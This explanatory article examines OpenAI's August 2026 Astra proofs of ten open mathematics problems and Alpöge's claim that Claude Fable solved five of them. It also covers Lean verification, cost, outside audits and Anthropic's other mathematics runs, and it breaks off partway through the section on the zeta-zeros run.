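# Claude Fable and five of OpenAI's ten Astra problems: the claim of August 2026

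## What OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026

On Saturday 1 August 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published new results on ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The results came from its model Astra, which the public could not yet use. About a day later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote on X that Claude Fable had solved five of the ten. Anthropic's customers had been using Fable for weeks. OpenAI's announcement left unclear how much of the success came from a better model and how much from the decision to give those ten problems to a strong model at all. Alpöge's posts bear on that question.

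### The models and when people could use them

OpenAI and Anthropic sell large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and answer in text. Customers use them through a chat application or through an API, which lets their own software send requests to a model. API customers pay for every token (a word or part of a word) in the input and output.

When OpenAI published Astra's proofs on 1 August 2026, the public could not yet use the model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credited the results to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), OpenAI describes Astra as a family of models for long tasks, in which several agents work in coordination. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September. The launch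 page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, explains that a limited set of organisations got access first, with paying ChatGPT users and API customers to follow over the next days.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest OpenAI model available to outsiders in the meantime. OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June, announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The general release followed on 9 July, according to developer documentation from the software company Box. Sol matters here mostly because OpenAI used its prices to say what Astra's work had cost.

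Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that both share the same underlying model. Fable is for general use and has strong safeguards. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each request. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the classifiers looked for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models; Anthropic's own apps passed flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the API refused them. Mathematics is not among those subjects, so the difference between Fable and Mythos should be small for pure mathematics.

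On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back on 1 July. Fable had therefore been available for three days in June and all of July when OpenAI published its ten results. The Fable in Alpöge's posts is Fable 5. Its successor, Fable 5.1, was not released until 1 September, two days before GPT-6 Astra, according to the chronology in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026).

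### Open problems, proofs and Lean certificates

An open problem is a precisely stated question that experts don't know the answer to, though someone may already have answered it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of the problems left behind by Paul Erdős, a prolific Hungarian mathematician. Quanta Magazine counted 111 of them that went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some had been solved years before anyone connected the solution to the list. OpenAI had already made an embarrassing mistake of this kind. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then its vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, when the model had found papers that Bloom didn't know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" and Weil deleted the post. SiliconANGLE reports that Bloom called Astra's ten results "big news".

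Open problems vary in difficulty. The research group Epoch AI points out that many Erdős problems never attracted much attention and were solved with modest effort once someone tried, while others became central to whole fields.

A proof settles such a question by a chain of steps, each of which follows from earlier steps or from axioms, the few assumptions mathematicians accept without proof. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, but someone still has to prove that it is a counterexample. Other mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which is slow, and OpenAI had just given them 249 pages across eight fields.

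OpenAI therefore attached a Lean certificate to each result. Lean is a formal language for writing proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks every step. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a reading of the published files by the software company noze, explains that if the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote the proof.

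A Lean file can compile without proving its theorem if it adds an axiom that assumes the hard part or uses "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. The ten main files do neither, and their metadata list only the three standard axioms of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Elsewhere, the repository uses "sorry" deliberately, in exercises that let an independent checker called Comparator re-verify the proofs, which is a useful second check. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, a blog on AI-written Lean proofs, warns newcomers against trusting such a proof merely because it compiles, and recommends keeping the bare statement of the theorem in a separate file and checking the proof against it.

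The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the problem in the title, so a person has to compare them. Suppose the Lean file defined "sofic", the property in the third problem, a little more strictly than group theorists do. The kernel would accept a proof that some group fails the stricter test, but the real question would still be open. OpenAI made the comparison fairly easy, because the repository lists twelve main theorems by noze's count, and a sceptic has only those twelve statements to read. There are presumably twelve rather than ten because problems 5 and 10 each contain two results. On 1 August the files gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun.

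A certificate can also assure a reader for certain that a theorem is true without showing why the method works or what else it might prove. It doesn't show whether the work is original either. Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra’s results on the ten maths problems?* (2026) points out that a formal check cannot reveal whether someone published the same idea seven years earlier.

### The ten problems

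The numbering below follows OpenAI's manuscript, *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, which has the same title as the announcement. Alpöge's claim concerns numbers 4 to 8.

1. High-dimensional sphere packing: a lower ceiling on how densely equal balls can fill a space of very many dimensions.
2. Binary and spherical codes: lower ceilings on how many code words, or points on a sphere, can all keep a given distance from one another.
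3. Non-sofic groups: the first known group (a mathematical description of a set of symmetries) that shufflings of finite sets cannot approximate.
4. Connes's rigidity conjecture: a disproof of the idea that, for one class of groups, a related algebraic object always identifies the group it came from.
5. Arithmetic circuit complexity: a higher minimum for the number of arithmetic operations it takes to compute the permanent, a close relative of the determinant.
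6. Quantum parallel repetition: a proof that when two players who share quantum entanglement cannot be sure of winning a game once, their chance of winning many copies at once shrinks exponentially.
7. Closest vector problem: a proof that even a rough approximation to the nearest point of a high-dimensional grid is hard to compute.
8. Ehrhart's volume conjecture: the largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it.
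9. Multicolor Ramsey numbers: a proof that the size at which a network must contain a one-coloured triangle grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours.
10. Compactness and degeneracy: counterexamples to two conjectures about how many links a network can have while it avoids certain patterns.

Numbers 3, 4, 8 and 10 settle their problems, each of which was a yes-or-no question or a conjecture. Numbers 1, 2, 5 and 7 improve a bound but leave a gap. In number 1, the best general upper bound on packing density in *d* dimensions had been roughly 2 to the power −0.5991*d* since 1978. Astra's proof lowers it to roughly 2 to the power −0.6044*d*, the first improvement of that exponent in 48 years. The manuscript also proves that the same method, Cohn and Elkies's linear program, can never do better, but the density of the best packing is still unknown. When people say that ten problems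 were solved, and that Fable solved five of them, "solved" means that a model proved the theorem in OpenAI's manuscript, which is sometimes less than the whole problem.

OpenAI has since softened its own wording. On 1 August it wrote that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Within a week, after mathematicians complained that recent papers had not been credited, that sentence was gone. Il Foglio found that it had been replaced by a statement that Astra had solved or made progress on long-standing open problems. By the September launch the phrase was "substantial progress", as quoted in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

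### What OpenAI released, and who did the work

Besides the announcement, OpenAI released the 249-page manuscript, the Lean certificates on the code-sharing site GitHub, and *How the Ideas Came Together*, a document about how the model had reached its proofs. OpenAI introduced this document as "a model's narration of its thinking process", but it is less direct than that suggests. According to its abstract, an AI model reconstructed the story from the finished papers and the original chains of thought (the working text that Astra produced on the way to an answer). OpenAI did not release the chains of thought themselves. The narration does include failures. For sphere packing, it describes a first approach through a standard inequality that got stuck at a weaker bound, and explains why refining that approach would not have worked.

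OpenAI also did not release the prompts. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog entry that borrows OpenAI's title, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the package "a decent level of transparency" but asked for the prompts. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much direction Astra received, and anyone who wants to try another model on the same problems has to guess at the conditions.

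According to OpenAI, Astra generated the mathematical arguments, people working with the same model turned them into manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Further down the same page, OpenAI writes that its staff "helped" with the formalisation too, so that step was perhaps less automatic than the first description suggests. The company takes responsibility for correctness but declines to claim human authorship because it says this would misrepresent where the ideas came from. People also chose the problems and decided which results to publish, and OpenAI calls the ten "a selection".

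### The $2,000 figure

The most quoted number in the announcement is about $2,000, OpenAI's estimate of the price, at Sol's API rates, of all the tokens "needed to find solutions". Willison took this to mean up to $2,000 for each problem. The sentence reads more naturally as a total for all ten, about $200 each on average, and SiliconANGLE, noze and Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* all treat it as a total.

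ndurner's *GPT 5.6 release* lists Sol's rates as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. If nearly all of the cost was output, $2,000 would pay for about 67 million tokens, or nearly seven million per problem. The $2,000 figure is also hypothetical, because Astra had no price in August. OpenAI set its rates in September at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates the same tokens would have cost between $3,300 and $4,000, which is still very little for ten research results.

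The figure's omissions are the larger difficulty. It covers finding the solutions, so it probably excludes the writing and the Lean translation, which came afterwards. Nor does it include the cost of training Astra or the salaries of the people who picked problems and prepared papers. It is also unclear whether unsuccessful runs on the ten problems count among the tokens "needed".

Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how many there were or what the failures cost. Astra may have solved ten out of fifteen problems or ten out of several hundred, and these would be very different models. In Il Foglio, Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, compared this to a lottery,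 where the price of the winning ticket does not tell you what the player spent. I think the $2,000 is a believable figure for what a successful search costs, but it doesn't show how often a search succeeds.

### From the announcement to Alpöge's posts

- Saturday 1 August: OpenAI publishes the announcement, the manuscript, the narration and the Lean files. Willison remarks the same day that there is no news of how many problems Astra failed to solve.
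- Sunday 2 August: Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, has just published a long analysis of how little OpenAI revealed. A couple of hours later, by his account in Marcus, in *Two critical updates re*, he reads Alpöge's post on X: after about 24 hours, Fable has half of the ten.

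## What Alpöge claimed and what was published

Almost everything known about the Fable runs comes from a few posts that Alpöge wrote on X on Sunday 2 August. He began, "so after 24h i have half of them with fable", and then listed problems 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. In OpenAI's list these are Connes's rigidity conjecture, the permanent, quantum parallel repetition, the closest vector problem and Ehrhart's volume conjecture.

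Alpöge remarked that OpenAI's announcement had little about prompting, so he described his own conditions. The runs were "totally autonomous" and used a "generic prompt", with "no internet" and "paranoia to ensure no information leaked". He didn't define these terms. "Autonomous" normally means that no person gives the model mathematical help between the first prompt and the answer. A generic prompt would fit any problem and contains no hint about the one at hand. The internet mattered because OpenAI's proofs had been online for a day, and a model with a search tool could have looked them up. "Paranoia" presumably means further precautions to keep a published solution, or any hint of it, from reaching the model, but he didn't list them.

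He added that the set-up was similar to the one behind "my e.g. unit distance announcement". The unit-distance conjecture is about how many pairs of *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An unreleased OpenAI model had disproved it in May, so this was at least the second time Alpöge had worked on a problem for which OpenAI had already announced an answer.

"24h" is elapsed time, most likely counted from OpenAI's publication. It doesn't show how many copies of Fable worked on each problem, how many attempts failed, or what the computing cost. Five was an interim count, because Alpöge used the words "so far" when he compared the proofs. Fable may have failed on the other five problems, may still have been working on them, or may not have started them. There seems to be no later count.

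Alpöge thought Ehrhart's conjecture was the only problem so far on which Fable and Astra had found "basically the exact same argument", which implies that Fable took a different route on the other four. A model that had somehow seen OpenAI's proofs would be more likely to repeat them, so four different proofs would be decent evidence that Fable worked independently, though outsiders would need to see them first.

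By Monday the newsletter AI Breakfast was stating the claim more strongly, with the headline "Claude Fable replicates half of OpenAI Astra math proofs in 24 hours". Marcus was more careful and put "replicate" in quotation marks, because OpenAI had disclosed too little about its own runs for anyone to repeat them properly. The word is also wrong if four of the five arguments differ, because Fable then proved the same results again but did not reproduce Astra's proofs.

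### Who Alpöge is, and for whom he spoke

Alpöge is a number theorist by training. Alpöge's CV lists a Princeton doctorate from 2020, supervised by Manjul Bhargava, and a junior fellowship at Harvard from 2021 to 2025. By December 2025 Alpöge's personal page already named Anthropic as well. The newest paper on it, written with Bhargava and two others, settles Hilbert's tenth problem over all number fields. (The original problem asked for a general method to decide whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions.)

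Alpöge had become more widely known two weeks before the August posts. On 19 July, Fable was working on the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. It found a counterexample, which Alpöge announced (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*).

Most of Alpöge's papers are in number theory, but none of the five problems is. That makes it a little less likely that he steered Fable towards the solutions, even by accident. It also means that if he read the five proofs himself within a day, he did so as a non-specialist.

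He wrote in the first person, on X, about something he had done over a weekend. But he worked for Anthropic, OpenAI's direct competitor, and had an obvious interest in the outcome. Anthropic has called him one of its "own mathematicians" in an account of another result by Claude, and he planned to put the proofs on what he called "the cdn site", evidently the company's file server. Anthropic itself does not seem to have made any statement about the five problems, so it is accurate to attribute the claim to Alpöge but not to the company.

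### What came out afterwards

Alpöge intended to publish the proofs. He explained that X does not accept PDFs, so he would add them to the thread once they were on the server, with a delay "given the time and weekend". This suggests that he already had written proofs in some form.

As of Wednesday 5 August, no proofs, prompts, logs, costs or Lean files had been published. None seem to have been uploaded by early December 2026 either, although a PDF on a file server is easy to miss if nobody links to it. A technical obstacle is unlikely to explain a four-month delay. Anthropic has since used the same server for other mathematics, including a report on how Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in a run that began on 7 August.

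The table compares what each side has made public.

| Item | OpenAI, for Astra's ten results | Alpöge, for Fable's five |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the theorem | Exact, in the manuscript and in Lean | Problem numbers only |
| Written proof | 249-page manuscript | Promised as PDFs, apparently never posted |
| Lean certificate | For all ten | None known |
| Prompt | Not released | Not released; described as "generic" |
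| Log of the run | Not released; a model's reconstruction instead | Not released |
| Cost | Roughly $2,000 in tokens for finding the solutions | Not stated; only the 24 hours |
| Failures | Admitted, but neither listed nor counted | Not stated; the other five have no reported outcome |

OpenAI's package covers the mathematics far better, but the two sides are much closer in what they disclose about how the models worked, because neither has published a prompt or a log. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether Fable and Astra received comparable instructions, or even whether both had to find the answer without help, in Alpöge's sense.

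Alpöge's claim does have one advantage over OpenAI's, whose ten successes are, in Marcus's words, "a numerator without a denominator". Alpöge took his problems from someone else's public list, so his five successes came from at most ten problems. It would still be good to know whether he tried all ten.

### Outside checks, problem by problem

Mathematicians have examined all five theorems since August, but only OpenAI's proofs of them. The broadest survey is *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 10 September 2026). It draws on 18 assessments of individual chapters, gathered by 27 August, and reports no surviving confirmed error in any principal result. Sienicki and Sienicki did some of the reviewing and used AI to help write the article, so it is more a useful collection of evidence than an independent verdict.

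They also looked for support in follow-up papers, separate derivations and entries in the online encyclopedia MathWorld. Their list does not include Fable's five proofs. A second proof of the same theorem by a competitor's model would have been an obvious inclusion, so Fable's proofs were probably still unavailable in early September.

**Problem 4, Connes's rigidity conjecture.** The audit has only one assessment of OpenAI's chapter, which is favourable. Zhou (2026) gives a separate counterexample in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*. Zhou credits the construction mainly to Sol, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and a multi-agent research system called Danus, all working under Zhou's mathematical guidance. A preliminary manuscript existed by 27 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement. A publicly available model had thus already helped to disprove the conjecture, which makes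 Fable's success more believable. Zhou's guidance is an important difference, however, because Alpöge's conditions exclude it. In the August paper, Zhou discusses OpenAI's proof as concurrent work and does not mention a proof by Fable in that discussion.

According to three assessments, OpenAI's proofs for Problem 5, on the permanent, are sound. Their reservations are about credit, because some of the tools were well established and the new part is how the proofs apply them to the permanent.

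**Problem 6, quantum parallel repetition.** In an early review, the reviewers mistakenly objected that a condition in the proof used the probability of winning a game where it should have used the probability of losing. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which meant "not". The reviewers withdrew the objection after they looked at the typeset page.

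**Problem 7, the closest vector problem.** OpenAI showed that it is hard to find a grid point whose distance from a given point is at most *n* to the power 1/400 times the minimum, where *n* is the dimension. A later paper by Song proves a much stronger result, raising the exponent to just below 1/8. Song's theorem implies OpenAI's if the definitions and assumptions match. Sienicki and Sienicki consider it the strongest direct corroboration for any of the ten problems.

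**Problem 8, Ehrhart's volume conjecture.** One reviewer of the written proof wants minor changes. Another asks for a major revision because several analytic steps are too compressed for a reader to verify. This objection concerns the manuscript, and the Lean certificate still establishes the theorem. A paper by Liu, which discloses the use of Sol, Fable 5 and Danus, addresses the equality case, or which bodies reach the maximum volume. This complements OpenAI's inequality but does not prove it again.

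There is good outside evidence for the theorems and some evidence that public models could do research on two of them, but none of it comes from checking the proofs that Alpöge said he had.

### What Fable's proofs would have to show

OpenAI's Lean certificates already establish the five theorems, so Connes's conjecture is false and Ehrhart's is true even if all of Fable's proofs are wrong. It is still open whether Fable found valid proofs, and whether it found them unaided.

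A proof of a true theorem can still be wrong, and its errors can even be harder to notice, because a reader who knows that the conclusion is right has less reason to be suspicious. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI initially thought that one of its attempts at First Proof, a set of research problems for AI, was likely correct, then reassessed it after criticism from experts and the wider community, as Sienicki and Sienicki recall. The five new proofs across operator algebras, complexity theory and geometry, which came a day after the start, deserve at least the same caution.

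It also matters exactly which statements Fable proved, because results of different strength can solve the same problem. Zhou's paper refutes Connes's conjecture with one pair of different groups that have the same associated algebra, while OpenAI's theorem provides an infinite family of such groups. Both count as solving problem 4. For the permanent and the closest vector problem, the result is a numerical bound, and Fable's bounds could be weaker than Astra's, equal or better. "Half of them" doesn't distinguish these cases. The prompts would also show whether Alpöge asked for OpenAI's precise bound or just for progress on the problem.

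Checking the validity of Fable's proofs would now be fairly straightforward. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI published its Lean files under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others reuse them. If someone translated Fable's arguments into Lean, the checker could test them against OpenAI's formal statements. Wherever Fable had proved the same theorem or a stronger one, this would leave little doubt that the proof was valid.

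However, a Lean file could not show that Fable worked alone, because a proof copied from OpenAI's manuscript would also pass Lean's check. To judge whether it did, outsiders would need the prompts, the complete logs and a description of how Alpöge kept information from reaching Fable. They would still have to trust that the logs were complete.

Alpöge's later record makes his August claim more credible. In November he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) covered it on 21 November, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities verified the proof within days. Someone with that record is unlikely to have invented five proofs in August. It is more plausible that one of the five has a gap,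 or proves slightly less than OpenAI's theorem, than that the whole claim is baseless. But the Riemann proof convinced people because they could check it, and nobody outside Anthropic seems to have been able to check the five.

### Non-sofic groups in the chat interfaces

Problem 3 was not among Alpöge's five. Soon after his posts, though, reports appeared that both Fable and Sol had proved the existence of non-sofic groups in their ordinary chat interfaces. The detail about the interface is interesting because it implies that no special harness was necessary. (A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, divides work among copies and collects the results.)

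A group is non-sofic if permutations of a finite set cannot approximate every finite fragment of its multiplication table as accurately as one likes (Rényi Institute, 2026). There is good reason to think models other than Astra could prove that such a group exists. According to Scientific American, Astra's key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, and Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". A model that knew both papers mainly had to see that their ideas fit together.

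Very little is known about the prompts, however. A user who wrote "prove that a non-sofic group exists" instead of "is every group sofic?" would have given away the answer. A user who had read OpenAI's proof might also have mentioned one of the two papers. The chat applications can also search the web, where the complete solution had been available since 1 August. The reports don't include conditions like those Alpöge stated for his runs.

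It would therefore be a mistake to add problem 3 to Alpöge's list and say that Fable solved six of the ten. If Fable could solve it in a chat window, the problem's absence from the list after 24 hours also needs explaining. Perhaps Alpöge's run was still going, or it failed where another attempt succeeded, which is fairly common with these models. The people using the chat windows may also have given more help than they realised.

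## How Anthropic ran Claude on open problems in the summer of 2026

Alpöge's only description of the set-up behind his five proofs was that it was similar to the one for his unit-distance announcement in May. Anthropic's staff ran Claude on at least three other famous problems between May and August, and they described some of those runs in much more detail than others. Each run used a different model, and only the July run used Fable, so what they reported about one run may not apply to the five problems.

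### May: the unit-distance conjecture

A suitably scaled square grid of *n* points has many pairs exactly one unit apart, and in 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of *n* points has far more. Specifically, he conjectured that for some constant *C*, the number of such pairs never exceeds *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, an exponent that approaches 1 as *n* grows.

The disproof OpenAI announced on 20 May gives an infinite family of arrangements with polynomially more pairs, meaning at least *n* to the power 1 + *δ* for some fixed *δ* above zero. Most mathematicians had thought Erdős was right, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Nine mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a shorter version. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues trace the argument's crucial ideas to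 earlier work by number theorists.

Soon afterwards Sholto Douglas, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote on X that Mythos could solve the problem too, with a "cute, simple proof". He wrote this before Mythos 5 was released in June, so the model was either an earlier Mythos or a pre-release version. Douglas saw the result as a sign of "serious overhang", meaning that existing models could solve many open problems that nobody had given them.

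The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* describes the harness. It ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which a model can execute commands, edit files and start further copies of itself. The work went in three steps:

1. Several isolated copies of Mythos receive the problem, and each develops its own approaches.
2. One copy summarises what the others have found.
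3. The summary goes to further copies, which again work independently.

The isolation presumably keeps the copies from all settling on the same early idea, and the summary saves the second group from starting from scratch. Step 2 would be the weak point, because a wrong claim in the summary reaches every later copy. The number of copies and rounds does not seem to be public. It is also unclear whether "isolated" meant cut off from the internet or only from one another, and Alpöge's later promise of "no internet" depends on that distinction.

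Anthropic's team had built this harness after AI solved another Erdős problem, number 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Liam Price, who helped find that solution, had used a similar process by hand. According to Quanta Magazine, he would ask a chatbot for a proof, paste the answer into a fresh chat for checking, and repeat until the proof seemed to hold. A harness automates this loop and runs many of them at once.

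Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model but reportedly also found OpenAI's solution. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who had checked OpenAI's proof, called Anthropic's result "a bit worse". Anthropic published a version of the proof that another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, had prepared.

A one-page disproof under Alpöge's name is probably the same proof or a close variant. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, an entry in Reservoir, the Lean package index, presents a Lean version dated 11 June. It credits the one-page disproof to Alpöge and does not mention Mythos, so the link is an inference. If the inference is right, it explains Litt's remark.

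The one-page argument works in a number system that contains the whole numbers, the square root of −1 and the square roots of several primes. A well-chosen whole number factors in very many ways in this system, and counting arguments turn these factorisations into a large set of complex numbers with the same absolute value. Shifting a patch of points by any of these numbers moves every point the same distance, which can be rescaled to one unit. If the patch is large enough, most shifted points land on other points in it. Adding more square roots beats any choice of Erdős's constant *C*.

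This refutes the conjecture exactly as Erdős stated it. But the exponent still falls towards 1 as *n* grows, whereas OpenAI's stays at 1 + *δ*. OpenAI's construction gets that fixed gain from class field towers, which are infinite chains of ever larger number systems and require much more advanced theory. For a mathematician, OpenAI's theorem is clearly stronger, though the difference only matters for very large *n*. With *δ* = 0.01 and *C* = 1, the fixed power becomes larger once *n* has about 10 to the power 43 digits.

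So in May, "Mythos solved it too" probably meant that Mythos proved a weaker theorem by easier means, and may have found the stronger one as well. The same could easily have happened in August with the permanent and the closest vector problem.

### July: a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The July run used Fable itself. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put in its modern form in 1939, concerns polynomial maps. Such a map takes *n* complex numbers and returns *n* complex numbers, each a polynomial in the inputs. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches or squashes space around a point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map is reversible nearby, meaning that inputs close to that point all have different outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible and its inverse is also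 polynomial.

In one dimension this is easy, since a polynomial with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line. In three dimensions it is false. Fable's map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. This is easy to see at the origin, because the map near it is roughly (*z*, *y*, 2*x*), which doubles one coordinate and swaps two. Checking it everywhere else takes a page of algebra or a few seconds of computer time.

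Two inputs with the same output are then enough to refute the conjecture, and Fable's example has three. For the second and third inputs below, *xy* = −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2, which simplifies the arithmetic.

| Input (*x*, *y*, *z*) | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 + 0 = −1/4 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
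| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

The map has no inverse because three different inputs produce (−1/4, 0, 0). The example also settles the question in every higher dimension. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) explains that one can add further coordinates and leave them unchanged. The two-dimensional case was still open in August.

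Nobody is likely to have found this map by trying polynomials at random. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that the determinant of a typical map of this size has about 1,300 coefficients that would all have to cancel, far more than the number of coefficients one can choose. Tao then gives an explanation that other people worked out after the map was found. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different inputs give the same output. But if the linear factor's root is well away from the other two, it can still be identified after a small change in the cubic, so the map is reversible nearby. It remains surprising that a suitable slice of this picture is equivalent to ordinary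 three-dimensional space, and Tao has no fully satisfying reason for it.

It isn't known whether Fable reasoned like this. Akhil Mathew, the University of Chicago mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, complained about this gap, telling Fortune that one can check the example but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" (Roytburg 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*).

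Alpöge's post on X consisted of the map, the thanks to Mathew, and a joke, reproduced in Smithsonian Magazine, that his "other close friend fable" had worked during the World Cup final. According to a single footnote in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a post about the zeta function, the prompt included encouragement similar to what a colleague used in August. No one seems to have published how many copies of Fable took part, how many maps they tried or how long they searched.

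The missing log did little harm for this result because anyone could check the answer. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading figure in the Lean community, told Roytburg that someone had already verified it in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it in Isabelle, a different proof checker, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated 20 July. Others soon extended the result. According to Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gallagher had an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July and Speyer had a geometric explanation on 23 July. Gao's paper builds on their work and acknowledges help from Fable with the proofs and the writing.

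Outsiders could not check the claim about the five problems in the same way. If Alpöge had posted five short formulas on 2 August, they would have settled the matter by Monday, but proofs in complexity theory do not fit into a post on X, so readers had only his word.

### August: zeros of the Riemann zeta function

The best-documented run took place at almost the same time as the run on the five problems. Its decisive steps came on 3 and 4 August, a day or two after Alpöge's posts. But it used an unreleased research version of Claude, and its operator was Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician.

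The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function of a complex number, govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, still unproved in August, is that all the nontrivial zeros lie on one vertical line, called the critical line. For decades mathematicians had been proving that at least some fixed share of them lie there, and the record since 2020 was 5/12, or 41.7%. Claude raised it to two thirds, and to 67.25% with a refinement. The proof is in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Alpöge and Furman, 2026). Alpöge and Furman credit the mathematics to Claude and take responsibility for having checked it. The remaining zeros may well be on the line too, but the method does not prove that they are.

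#### The two sessions

In late July, Sumner told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude generated about 650 ideas and reviewed them critically. According to Alpöge and Furman, 106 survived as internally consistent fragments, but none amounted to even a partial proof.

In early August Sumner started a second session, with the files from the first still on the machine, and urged Claude to "take a big leap of faith in your capabilities". Claude refused at first. It sorted the 106 survivors into known theorems, restatements of the hypothesis, numerical checks and near-tautologies, and added that "confidence is not an input" to whether a proof holds up. Sumner urged it again ("you need to believe in yourself"), and Claude agreed to a full search on condition that it would honestly report whatever survived, even if nothing did.

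There is some reason to think prompts like these work. In December 2025, Price and his collaborator Kevin Barreto had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they made the problem sound easier than it was. Models have learned from human writing that famous problems are hard, and they may stop trying too early as a result, as Anthropic also suspects. But nobody seems to have run Claude on the same problem with and without the encouragement, so the effect is a guess.

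Over the two sessions Claude started about 60 subagents, copies of itself with separate assignments. Two of them found the key mathematical steps, 13 contributed supporting ideas, 30 got nowhere, 13 acted as hostile reviewers and two drafted the paper. Each of the searching agents had its own line of attack and three standing instructions:

- Write out an actual chain of reasoning and not just a claim.
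- Test the idea on functions that resemble the zeta function but for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false. An argument that "proves" the hypothesis for those as well must be wrong.
- Name the first step that lacks a full justification.

The whole effort used about 31 million output tokens. At Sol's price of $30 per million, which OpenAI used to estimate Astra's cost, that comes to $930 before any input tokens. This total is several times the average of $200 that OpenAI's figure implies for each of its ten problems, but it includes all the failures, which OpenAI's figure may not.

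#### How the result emerged

An agent labelled E2 was assigned to bound the number of negative eigenvalues of a matrix (eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches space in special directions). No agent was trying to count zeros on the line. After three and a half hours, E2 had found that its intended method gave no information, but that counting the positive eigenvalues instead gave a great deal.

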